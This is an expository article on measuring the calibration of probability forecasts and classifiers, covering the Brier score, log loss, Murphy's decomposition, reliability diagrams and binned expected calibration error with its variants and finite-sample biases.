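# Measuring calibration: expected calibration error, the Brier score and reliability diagrams

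## Scores and diagrams from weather forecasting, 1950 to 2014

Calibration, which meteorologists usually call reliability, is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. The same definition covers a doctor who puts probabilities on diagnoses and a computer program that attaches a probability to each label it gives a photograph. Meteorologists were well placed to develop the basic tools for checking calibration because they issue forecasts daily and soon learn the outcomes. Machine-learning researchers later adopted these tools.

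*On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) states the definition of calibration in terms of $\nu(x)$, the share of days on which the forecaster says $x$, and $\rho(x)$, the frequency of rain on those days. The forecaster is well calibrated if $\rho(x)=x$ for every $x$ the forecaster uses. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts rather than of a single one. A long run of dry days after forecasts of 0.7 would show miscalibration, but one such day would not.

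Two invented forecasters predict rain for the same 100 days, half of them rainy. Forecaster A gives a 0.9 probability of rain on 50 days, and it rains on 40 of them. On the other 50 days A gives 0.3, and it rains on 10. Forecaster B gives 0.5 every day. A is somewhat miscalibrated, since the frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2 where A said 0.9 and 0.3. B is perfectly calibrated, but B's forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day. DeGroot and Fienberg discuss B's strategy of quoting the long-run frequency of rain every day, and call such a forecaster "clearly useless" once that frequency is known.

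Calibration is also different from accuracy, the share of cases in which the more likely outcome happens. A's accuracy is 80 percent, because it rained on 40 of the days when A said 0.9 and stayed dry on 40 of the days when A said 0.3. If A had instead said 0.6 and 0.4 on those days, or 0.8 and 0.2, the accuracy would still be 80 percent, but the calibration would be worse in the first case and perfect in the second.

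Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from operational and experimental programmes in the United States that weather forecasters can use their own judgment to state reliable (well calibrated) probabilities.

### The Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried about forecasters who play the system. If a scoring scheme gives better marks for something other than the forecaster's real opinion, the forecaster will be tempted to hedge. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way", and proposed the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened. In its present form, for $N$ forecasts $p_t$ and outcomes $y_t$ (1 for rain, 0 for no rain),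 the score is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t-y_t)^2 .$$

Lower is better, and the range is 0 to 1. Brier's own version added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so for a two-way event it is exactly double and runs from 0 to 2. (His worked example of ten forecasts scores 0.19 on that scale, where saying 0.3 every time, the actual frequency of rain in those ten cases, would have scored 0.42.)

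For A, the 50 days at 0.9 contribute 40 terms of $0.1^2$ and 10 of $0.9^2$, which total 8.5. The 50 days at 0.3 contribute 10 terms of $0.7^2$ and 40 of $0.3^2$, which also total 8.5. A's Brier score is therefore 17/100, or 0.17. B's error is 0.5 every day, so B scores 0.25.

Why is there nothing to gain from hedging? Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is $q$ and says $p$. The score the forecaster should expect is

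$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't affect the last term, and the squared term is zero only when $p=q$. A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest report gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, but many reasonable-looking rules are not. Under the mean absolute error, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, and so does better by exaggerating. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) point out in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* that the error rate is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls, so the same forecaster would expect the same score for reporting 0.51 or 0.99.

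The other standard score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as log loss or cross-entropy. It is the mean of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[y_t\ln p_t+(1-y_t)\ln(1-p_t)\big].$$

The expected penalty for forecasting $p$ while believing $q$ is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, which is negative below $q$ and positive above it. The only minimum is therefore again at $p=q$, so NLL is strictly proper too. A's NLL is about 0.535, and B's is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693.

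Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory*, call the same quantity "ignorance" and take the logarithm to base 2. Ignorance is then the number of bits needed to tell the outcome to someone who has only the forecast, if both sides use the most efficient code the forecast allows.

The two scores part company over confident mistakes. These are the penalties for a single day on which the rain does not come:

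| Stated chance of rain | Brier penalty | NLL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

When an event doesn't happen, the Brier score penalizes a forecast of 0.999 hardly more than one of 0.99. Under negative log-likelihood (NLL), each extra nine adds about 2.3 to the penalty, and a single wrong forecast made with probability 1 makes the average over the entire record infinite. Roulston and Smith advise replacing forecasts of zero with small probabilities unless the event is impossible.

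The difference can reverse a ranking. If A had said 0.99 instead of 0.9, with the same weather, A's Brier score would rise only to 0.183, still much better than B's 0.25, but A's NLL would rise to 0.728, which is worse than B's. Roulston and Smith give an example in which the true chance is 0.25 and both forecasts are wrong, with one model saying 0.05 and the other 0.475. The expected Brier score is better for the first model (0.228 against 0.238), and the expected NLL is better for the second (0.669 against 0.787). Both scores are strictly proper, which guarantees only that the expected score is best when the forecast equals the true chance. Which of two wrong forecasts is worse depends on what the forecasts are for, and NLL seems the better guide where a false "almost never" would do serious harm.

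### Splitting the Brier score

A has a better Brier score than B but worse calibration, so the score must also measure something besides calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into its components. His derivation was long, but Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter one that needs only two extra sets of forecasts.

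Group the days by the forecast. In group $k$ the forecaster says $P_k$ on $n_k$ days, and rain falls on a fraction $f_k$ of them. Let $\bar o$ be the frequency of rain over all $N$ days. Now imagine a recalibrated forecaster who says $f_k$ wherever the real one said $P_k$, and a reference forecaster who says $\bar o$ every day. Adding and subtracting their scores changes nothing:

$$\text{Brier}=\big[\text{Brier}-\text{Brier}_{\text{recal}}\big]-\big[\text{Brier}_{\text{ref}}-\text{Brier}_{\text{recal}}\big]+\text{Brier}_{\text{ref}} .$$

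Within a group, the mean squared error of saying any fixed number $c$ is $(c-f_k)^2+f_k(1-f_k)$, by the same algebra that showed the score to be proper. Put $P_k$, $f_k$ and $\bar o$ in turn for $c$, subtract, and the brackets become

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(P_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

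Despite its name, the reliability term is a penalty, so zero is perfect. Resolution measures how far the frequency of rain in each group is from the overall frequency, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains and is largest when it rains half the time, which is a reason not to compare Brier scores from a desert and a rainy coast.

For A, the forecasts in both groups are off by 0.1, so reliability is 0.01. Both frequencies are 0.3 from the overall 0.5, so resolution is 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.25, and $0.01-0.09+0.25=0.17$, as before. For B, reliability and resolution are both 0, so the total is 0.25.

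| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.535 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

So a lower Brier score does not by itself mean better calibration. Here A's advantage comes entirely from resolution. A's fault is also easier to correct, because anyone who notices the pattern can read A's 0.9 as 0.8 and A's 0.3 as 0.2, which lowers the score to 0.16. Relabelling B's forecasts would not help, because B gives the same forecast every day.

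Resolution is close to what statisticians call sharpness, but not the same. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts, a property of the forecasts alone, and hold that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Resolution also depends on the outcomes, so a forecaster who says 0 or 1 at random is perfectly sharp but has little or no resolution.

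DeGroot and Fienberg proved that any strictly proper score, not just squared error, splits into a part for calibration and a part for what they call refinement, which is roughly resolution and uncertainty combined. Siegert's score differences also work for NLL. A's NLL of 0.535 is 0.035 for reliability, minus 0.193 for resolution, plus 0.693 for uncertainty.

The arithmetic is simple because A uses only two probabilities. A computer model may issue a different probability every time, so someone has to decide which forecasts to group together. Siegert took 27 forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the one before. Grouping them into five equal-width bins gave a reliability term of 0.022, while estimating the frequencies with a smooth fitted curve (logistic regression) gave 0.010. Both calculations used the same forecasts and summers, so a reported reliability term means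 little unless the estimation method is reported too.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability, so perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. A's diagram has two points, one at a stated probability of 0.9 and an observed frequency of 0.8, the other at 0.3 and 0.2. Both lie 0.1 below the diagonal. B's diagram has a single point in the centre, on the diagonal. The diagram also shows the terms of Murphy's split. Reliability is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared distance from the points to a horizontal line at the overall frequency. In both averages, each point is weighted by its number of days.

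Overconfident forecasts are too close to 0 or 1. Rain follows a forecast of 0.9 less than 90 percent of the time and a forecast of 0.1 more than 10 percent of the time. The points therefore lie below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, which makes the curve flatter than the diagonal. Underconfident forecasts give a curve steeper than the diagonal. A's points fit neither pattern because they run parallel to the diagonal and below it. A overstates the chance of rain every day, whether rain is likely or unlikely.

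Machine-learning diagrams often plot accuracy against confidence instead, where confidence is the probability that a model gives to its own answer. Points below the diagonal then show overconfidence. On these axes, A is overconfident about rain (0.9 stated, 0.8 correct) and underconfident about dry days (0.7 stated, 0.8 correct). Binned ECE, the most common calibration measure in machine learning, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy on this second kind of plot.

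Brier's 1950 paper includes a table with the data needed for a reliability diagram. It groups 85 rain forecasts into five probability bands. From the lowest band to the highest, rain occurred in 7, 10, 29, 40 and 50 percent of cases. The frequencies rise with the forecast probability, so the forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones. But rain followed only half of the forecasts of 80 percent or more, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

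He also warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are unless one knows how often the forecaster used each band. Forecasts near 0 and 1 are generally the most useful, but a point at 0.95 looks the same whether it represents forecasts for half the year or for one weekend, so the diagram traditionally comes with a histogram of the forecasts. The counts also show how far to trust each point. If A had said 0.9 on only two days, the observed frequency could only have been 0, 0.5 or 1, none of which is close to 0.9.

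Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points will stray from the diagonal by chance. In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) added consistency bars, which show how far each point could plausibly stray if the forecasts were reliable. The simplest version of the method keeps the forecasts as issued, simulates an outcome for each one using its stated probability, and recalculates the observed frequencies. After many repetitions, the bar is drawn to cover the middle 90 percent, for example, of the results. A point outside its bar would be unlikely if the forecasts were reliable.

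A's groups are simple enough that the bars can be calculated from the binomial distribution, without simulation. If 0.9 were right, the frequency over 50 days would fall between 0.82 and 0.96 about nine times in ten. A's 0.80 is just outside that range. For the forecasts of 0.3, the bar runs from 0.20 to 0.40, and A's 0.20 is on its edge. The gap is 0.1 in both cases, but the evidence against A is fairly good at 0.9 and weak at 0.3. With ten times as many days and the same frequencies, the bars would shrink to about 0.88 to 0.92 and 0.27 to 0.33, and chance would not plausibly explain either gap.

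A miscalibrated forecaster with a short record may still have points inside the bars. On a diagram with ten points and 90 percent bars, one point should fall outside on average even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The bars are centred on the diagonal because they are calculated by assuming that the forecasts are calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish these bars from confidence bands, which surround the estimated curve and show where the true curve may lie. They also devised a diagram that needs no fixed bins.

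The simulation also treats the days as independent, but the weather on one day often resembles the weather on the day before. In *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010) found that when successive values are similar, as with hourly wind power, points can stray further from the diagonal than bars based on independent draws allow for, even if the forecasts are perfectly reliable. They thought the assumption might be acceptable for yes-or-no events, since the days with any one forecast value may be scattered thinly through the record. That reasoning is weaker for A, who says 0.9 on half of all days, so the bars above are probably a little too narrow.

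## Expected calibration error and what it leaves out, 2015 to 2019

Anyone comparing dozens of models wants a single number instead of dozens of reliability diagrams. The Brier score is a single number, but it mixes calibration with resolution. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, proposed two numbers that summarize the diagram alone. They divided the forecasts of a yes-or-no event into $K$ bins (ten, in their experiments) and compared the mean forecast $e_i$ in each bin with the observed frequency $o_i$. If $P(i)$ is the share of forecasts in bin $i$,

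$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}P(i)\,|o_i-e_i|,\qquad \text{MCE}=\max_i|o_i-e_i| .$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest such distance. Forecaster A was off by 0.1 at both 0.9 and 0.3, so A's ECE is 0.1. Forecaster B's ECE is 0, so B ranks above A on ECE, the reverse of their order on the Brier score and NLL.

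High accuracy does not guarantee a low ECE. In one of Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues' simulations, a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) got 99 percent of cases right but had an ECE of 0.14. Their recalibration method reduced the ECE to 0.00 and left accuracy at 99 percent.

### The version for neural networks

An image classifier with 100 classes gives each photograph 100 probabilities, and the 2015 formula covers only one. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, kept only the highest, the model's confidence in its own answer. They cut the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width, 15 in their main results, and computed

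$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big| ,$$

where $|B_m|$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}$ is their mean confidence. This is the binned ECE that became standard. The bins are needed because a network may never give exactly the same confidence twice. For A, the confidences are 0.9 and 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.8 both times, so ECE is again 0.1, and for B it is again 0.

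Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016:

| | Test error | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| ResNet | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.50 |
| ResNet after temperature scaling | 27.8% | 1.3% | 1.04 |

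The ResNet was far more accurate than LeNet and had a lower NLL, but its ECE was more than three times as high. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one fitted number before converting them to probabilities, removed most of the ECE. It can't change which class has the highest probability, so the classification error stayed the same.

Guo and colleagues also found that late in the training of a similar ResNet, its test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while its test NLL got worse. Their explanation is that a network which already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training NLL by becoming more confident. On new images some of those confident answers are wrong, and NLL penalizes them heavily. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks with weaker regularization (less restraint on the size of their weights), though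 Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the increase.

The finding applies to the models of its period. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models and found the newest among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that a still newer group was *under*confident. One of these models, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.094, against 0.038 for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because it takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so Hekler and colleagues read the direction from reliability diagrams.

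A method can also lower ECE while making the classifier much less accurate. Histogram binning recalibrates a model by replacing every probability in a bin with the frequency observed there on separate data. When Guo and colleagues applied it separately to each of the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet, one network's ECE fell from 6.3 to 4.5 percent, but its test error rose from 22.6 to 48.3 percent. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) note in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that even a model that gives every class the same probability for every image minimizes ECE. If the classes are equally common, this is B's strategy with more classes.

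### Top-label and class-wise calibration

In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, a workshop paper expanded in 2020, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) argued that ECE was unfit for comparing recalibration methods, which is how researchers were then using it. One objection is that ECE uses only the top probability, while a doctor may also care a great deal about the second most likely disease. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, give the example of a model that predicts the probabilities of tumour grades 1 to 4. The predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3) both have a confidence of 0.5, but the chance of a grade 3 or 4 tumour is 0.2 in the first and 0.4 in the second, which could change the treatment.

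Another objection is that ECE pools the classes. Suppose a forecaster says "rain, 70 percent" on 50 days and is right on 80 percent of them, and says "dry, 70 percent" on another 50 and is right on 60 percent. Overall, 70 percent of the forecasts are correct, which matches the stated confidence, so ECE is zero. Yet it rained on 80 percent of the first set of days, when the forecaster gave rain a 70 percent chance, and on 40 percent of the second set, when the forecaster gave it a 30 percent chance.

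Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, distinguish three conditions:

- *Top-label* calibration (they call it confidence calibration): among answers with confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are correct.
- *Class-wise* calibration: for every class, among cases that give the class probability $q$, a fraction $q$ belong to it.
- *Full* calibration: among cases with the same complete list of probabilities, the classes occur in exactly those proportions.

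A statistical test at the 1 percent level did not reject top-label calibration for a temperature-scaled network on CIFAR-10 ($p=0.017$), but it did reject class-wise calibration ($p<0.0001$). The errors for two of the classes were in opposite directions. A single temperature can't correct both because it applies the same scaling to every class.

Class-wise calibration is still weaker than full calibration. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, constructed a three-class model that makes six predictions equally often. Each row shows one prediction, with the true frequencies in brackets:

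| Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.1 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.7) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.3 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.6 (0.6) |
| 0.3 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.5) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| 0.6 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| 0.6 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.1 (0.1) |

The model's top probability is always 0.6, and its top class is correct 60 percent of the time on average. The model gives class 1 a probability of 0.1 in the first two rows, where the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. The other values and classes work out the same way, so the model is calibrated both top-label and class-wise, even though none of its six predicted distributions matches the true class frequencies.

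### Crowded bins and cancelling errors

Neural networks are usually very confident, so with 10 to 20 equal-width bins, most predictions fall in the top one or two. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which all 2,000 of a model's answers to questions about images fell in the top bin, with a mean confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 55.6 percent. Part of this may be an artefact of how the study computed confidence from short answers. When only one bin is in use, ECE is the difference between average confidence and accuracy, here about 0.44, and does not show whether the more confident answers were more often right.

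Errors within a bin can also cancel. Nixon and colleagues constructed 1,000 predictions, 450 with confidence 0.52 that are all wrong and 550 with confidence 0.58 that are all right. With ten bins, all of them fall between 0.5 and 0.6. The mean confidence there is $0.45\times0.52+0.55\times0.58=0.553$ and the accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.003, which looks almost perfect. With 15 bins, a boundary at 0.533 separates the two groups, and

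$$\text{ECE}=0.45\times|0-0.52|+0.55\times|1-0.58|=0.465 .$$

Twenty bins also give 0.465. A real classifier is unlikely to go from always wrong to always right between 0.52 and 0.58, but smaller errors can cancel in less extreme cases. With only two bins, A's confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 would both fall in the upper bin, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.8, so A's ECE would drop from 0.1 to 0.

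Pooling different sources of data has the same effect. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, computes ECE separately for each held-out group of images and averages the results, so that overestimates in one group don't offset underestimates in another.

### Static and adaptive calibration error

Nixon and colleagues proposed replacements. *Static calibration error* (SCE) keeps the equal-width bins but uses every class's probability, and bins each class separately:

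$$\text{SCE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\text{ECE}_k,\qquad \text{ECE}_k=\sum_{b}\frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b,k)-\text{conf}(b,k)\big| .$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and $\text{ECE}_k$ is the 2015 formula applied to class $k$ alone. Of the $N$ cases, $n_{bk}$ have a probability for class $k$ that falls in bin $b$; $\text{conf}(b,k)$ is the mean of those probabilities, and $\text{acc}(b,k)$ is the share of those cases that belong to class $k$. For A, the gap is 0.1 for both rain and dry days, so SCE is 0.1. The forecaster whose errors on rainy and dry days cancelled also has an SCE of 0.1, although its ECE was 0.

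Nixon and colleagues write that with unlimited data and bins, SCE is zero only if the model is calibrated. This is true under their class-wise definition of calibration, but the three-class model above would also score zero.

*Adaptive calibration error* (ACE) changes the bins as well. For each class, it sorts the $N$ probabilities and divides them into $R$ ranges with equal numbers of cases, so that the bins are narrow where predictions are dense:

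$$\text{ACE}=\frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big|\text{acc}(r,k)-\text{conf}(r,k)\big| .$$

Equal-count bins would have exposed the problem in the constructed example. Splitting the same 1,000 confidences into ten bins of 100 leaves only one bin with both right and wrong answers, and the average gap is 0.423. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that an equal-count bin can become very wide where predictions are sparse, and errors can then cancel inside it.

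Both measures shrink as the number of classes grows. For any one class, the gaps can't add up to more than the class's frequency plus its mean predicted probability. Each of these sums to 1 across classes, so SCE and ACE, which average over the $K$ classes, cannot exceed $2/K$. The worst possible score is 0.2 with ten classes and 0.002 with ImageNet's 1,000, so scores are not comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes. Most predicted probabilities on ImageNet are also tiny, since at most 100 of the 1,000 for each image can reach 0.01. Nixon and colleagues therefore added a thresholded version, TACE, which drops probabilities below a cut-off such as 0.01 or 0.001.

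The user also has to choose the cut-off. Ashukha and colleagues found that TACE was highly sensitive to both the cut-off and the number of bins, and did not rank methods consistently. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used program for SCE departs from the definition by combining the classes before it takes the gaps. A published SCE value could therefore have been computed either way.

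### Do the new measures work better?

Histogram binning gives the clearest evidence that ECE can flatter a method. Nixon and colleagues compared the ordinary version, which pools the classes, with one that treats each class separately. They scored both on ImageNet by ECE and by a class-conditional ECE, which still uses only the top probability but computes the gaps within each class:

| | ECE | Class-conditional ECE |
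|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.0669 | 0.2237 |
| Histogram binning, pooled | 0.0147 | 0.1810 |
| Histogram binning, by class | 0.0831 | 0.1561 |

Pooled histogram binning removes 78 percent of the miscalibration measured by ECE, but only 19 percent of that measured by the class-conditional version. Each method does best on the measure that groups the data the same way it does, which is a good reason not to evaluate a method by the quantity it was built to reduce. Some of the large class-conditional values are probably sampling noise, though, because with 1,000 classes each bin contains few images, and small samples inflate absolute gaps.

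Nixon and colleagues then varied five two-way choices: equal-width or equal-count bins, the top class or all classes, pooled or separate classes, a threshold of 0.01 or none, and absolute gaps (the L1 norm) or squared ones (L2). They used the resulting 32 measures to rank eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one measure. Temperature scaling came first under four measures, all of which were ECE or close variants that used equal-width bins, the top class and pooled classes. It came seventh under five others.

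Changing only ECE's bins, from equal-width to equal-count, moved temperature scaling from first place to fifth. The SCE and ACE rankings differed only in the order of third and fourth place. But in the version of SCE that pools the classes, the same change of bins put a different method first and moved temperature scaling from second place to fifth. The published results are ranks without scores or margins of error, so some of these reversals may involve methods that were nearly tied.

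The paper recommends treating classes separately and using equal-count bins and the L2 norm, partly because of how consistently the measures rank methods and models. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The first column below shows how consistent rankings on CIFAR-10 stayed when the number of bins varied from 10 to 50. The other columns show how closely different measures agreed in ranking ten models on each of three image sets (Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and MNIST contains images of handwritten digits).

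| | Across bin counts | Across measures, CIFAR-10 | Across measures, Fashion-MNIST | Across measures, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-count bins | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Equal-width bins | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Separate classes | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pooled classes | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| L2 norm | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| L1 norm | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

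These figures support the recommendations only in part. Equal-count bins are clearly steadier when the number of bins changes, but equal-width measures agree better with one another on all three image sets. L2 measures agree better with one another than L1 measures on two of the three sets, but are less steady when the number of bins changes. The paper also reports better results with L2 when a temperature is chosen to minimize the measure. On ImageNet, temperatures chosen with L2 measures gave a lower average ECE than those chosen with L1 (0.027 against 0.054), but on CIFAR-10 they gave a higher one (0.016 against 0.012).

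A measure could also give the same ranking at every bin count and still be wrong. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true calibration error on real data, so the rankings can't be checked against it. The case for class-wise measures seems to rest less on these correlations than on the fact that people use probabilities other than the highest one. The best argument for equal-count bins is that they don't put most of the bins where there are few predictions.

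Researchers adopted the advice unevenly. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also argued for all-class measures and equal-count bins, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses SCE and ACE. But Minderer and colleagues (100 bins) and Hekler and colleagues (15 bins) adopted only the equal-count bins and still measured just the top class.

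## Estimating calibration error from a finite sample, 2019 to 2026

Calibration error is the average gap between each stated probability and how often the event happens when exactly that probability is stated. Binned ECE estimates this error, but it can be too low because gaps cancel within a bin, or too high because outcomes vary by chance. Using more bins reduces the cancelling but leaves fewer cases in each bin, which increases the effect of chance.

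Much of the research on this problem squares the gaps (the L2 norm), but papers differ on whether they then take the square root. Forecaster A is off by 0.1 every day, which gives an error of 0.01 without the square root and 0.1 with it. Both versions are called L2 calibration error, so published figures are easy to misread.

### How binning hides error

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data the binned error can't exceed the true error. Let $r(z)$ be the gap between a forecast $z$ and the true frequency of the event given that forecast. Binning averages the gaps in a bin and then squares the result, whereas the true squared error averages the squares. Squaring is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality

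$$\big(\mathbb{E}[r(Z)\mid \text{bin}]\big)^2\le \mathbb{E}\big[r(Z)^2\mid \text{bin}\big].$$

If half the forecasts in a bin are 0.1 too high and half are 0.1 too low, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.01. The same argument works for absolute gaps. It also shows that splitting a bin never lowers the binned error, so finer bins give a closer lower bound.

The binned error can be far below the true error. In an example by Kumar and colleagues, all the forecasts are very close to 0.5. Within each bin, the event always happens after the lower forecasts and never after the higher ones, and the dividing point is chosen so that the event's overall frequency equals the mean forecast. The binned error is therefore 0, although every forecast is off by at least 0.49. This is a more extreme version of Nixon and colleagues' example with confidences of 0.52 and 0.58, and a similar example exists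 for any set of bins fixed in advance.

Real classifiers are unlikely to be that extreme, so Kumar and colleagues also tested an ImageNet network with 64.3 percent accuracy. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used another 5,000 to set equal-count bins, and measured the rooted error of its top-label confidence on a further 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins.

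### How chance adds error

Even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely match the observed frequencies exactly. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the resulting error for a calibrated model whose forecasts are uniform between 0 and 1. In a bin of $n_j$ cases, the expected squared gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency is $v/n_j$, where $v$ is the average of $z(1-z)$ in that bin. The bin is weighted by its share of the cases, $n_j/n$, so it adds $v/n$ to the squared error however many cases it contains. Since $z(1-z)$ averages 1/6 over the whole range, $K$ bins add about $K/(6n)$.

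With 15 bins and 1,000 cases, the expected squared error is therefore 0.0025, or 0.05 after taking the square root, although the true error is zero. The same model's ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, would be about 0.04 with 1,000 cases and about 0.012 with 10,000. Guo and colleagues' temperature-scaled ResNet had an ECE of 0.013 on a test set of 10,000 cases. Its confidences were not uniform, but a score that low is hard to distinguish from that of a perfectly calibrated model.

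The same arithmetic applies to the ImageNet result. Spreading 25,000 images over 100 bins, for example, could add as much as 0.001 to the squared error. The rise from 0.02 to 0.04 is a rise from 0.0004 to 0.0016 in squared error, so noise could explain a good part of it if the measurements weren't corrected for noise.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied both problems by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers and drew artificial samples from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error (in its square-root form). The binned estimate was sometimes too low and sometimes too high, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size.

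The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. With 5,000 cases, such a model could still have a measured error of 2 percent. With 200 cases, a measured error of 12 percent could correspond to a true error of 5 or 8 percent, depending on how the model's confidences were distributed. Detecting a true error of 2 percent with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, only errors above 10 percent were reliably detectable.

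Roelofs and colleagues proposed ECE-sweep, which keeps adding bins as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. With equal-count bins, its average absolute bias was about 30 percent smaller than that of the debiased estimator described below. But the test favoured ECE-sweep because all the simulated calibration curves rose steadily, as the method assumes.

### Subtracting the noise

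Chance adds a predictable amount to each squared gap, so one can estimate that amount and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues took this correction from meteorology. In the notation of Murphy's split, where the forecaster says $P_k$ in $n_k$ of the $N$ cases and the event happens in a fraction $f_k$ of those, the debiased estimate is

$$\hat{\mathcal E}^2=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\left[(P_k-f_k)^2-\frac{f_k(1-f_k)}{n_k-1}\right].$$

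Without the last term, this is the plug-in estimator. Both versions estimate the squared error, although Kumar and colleagues define calibration error as its square root.

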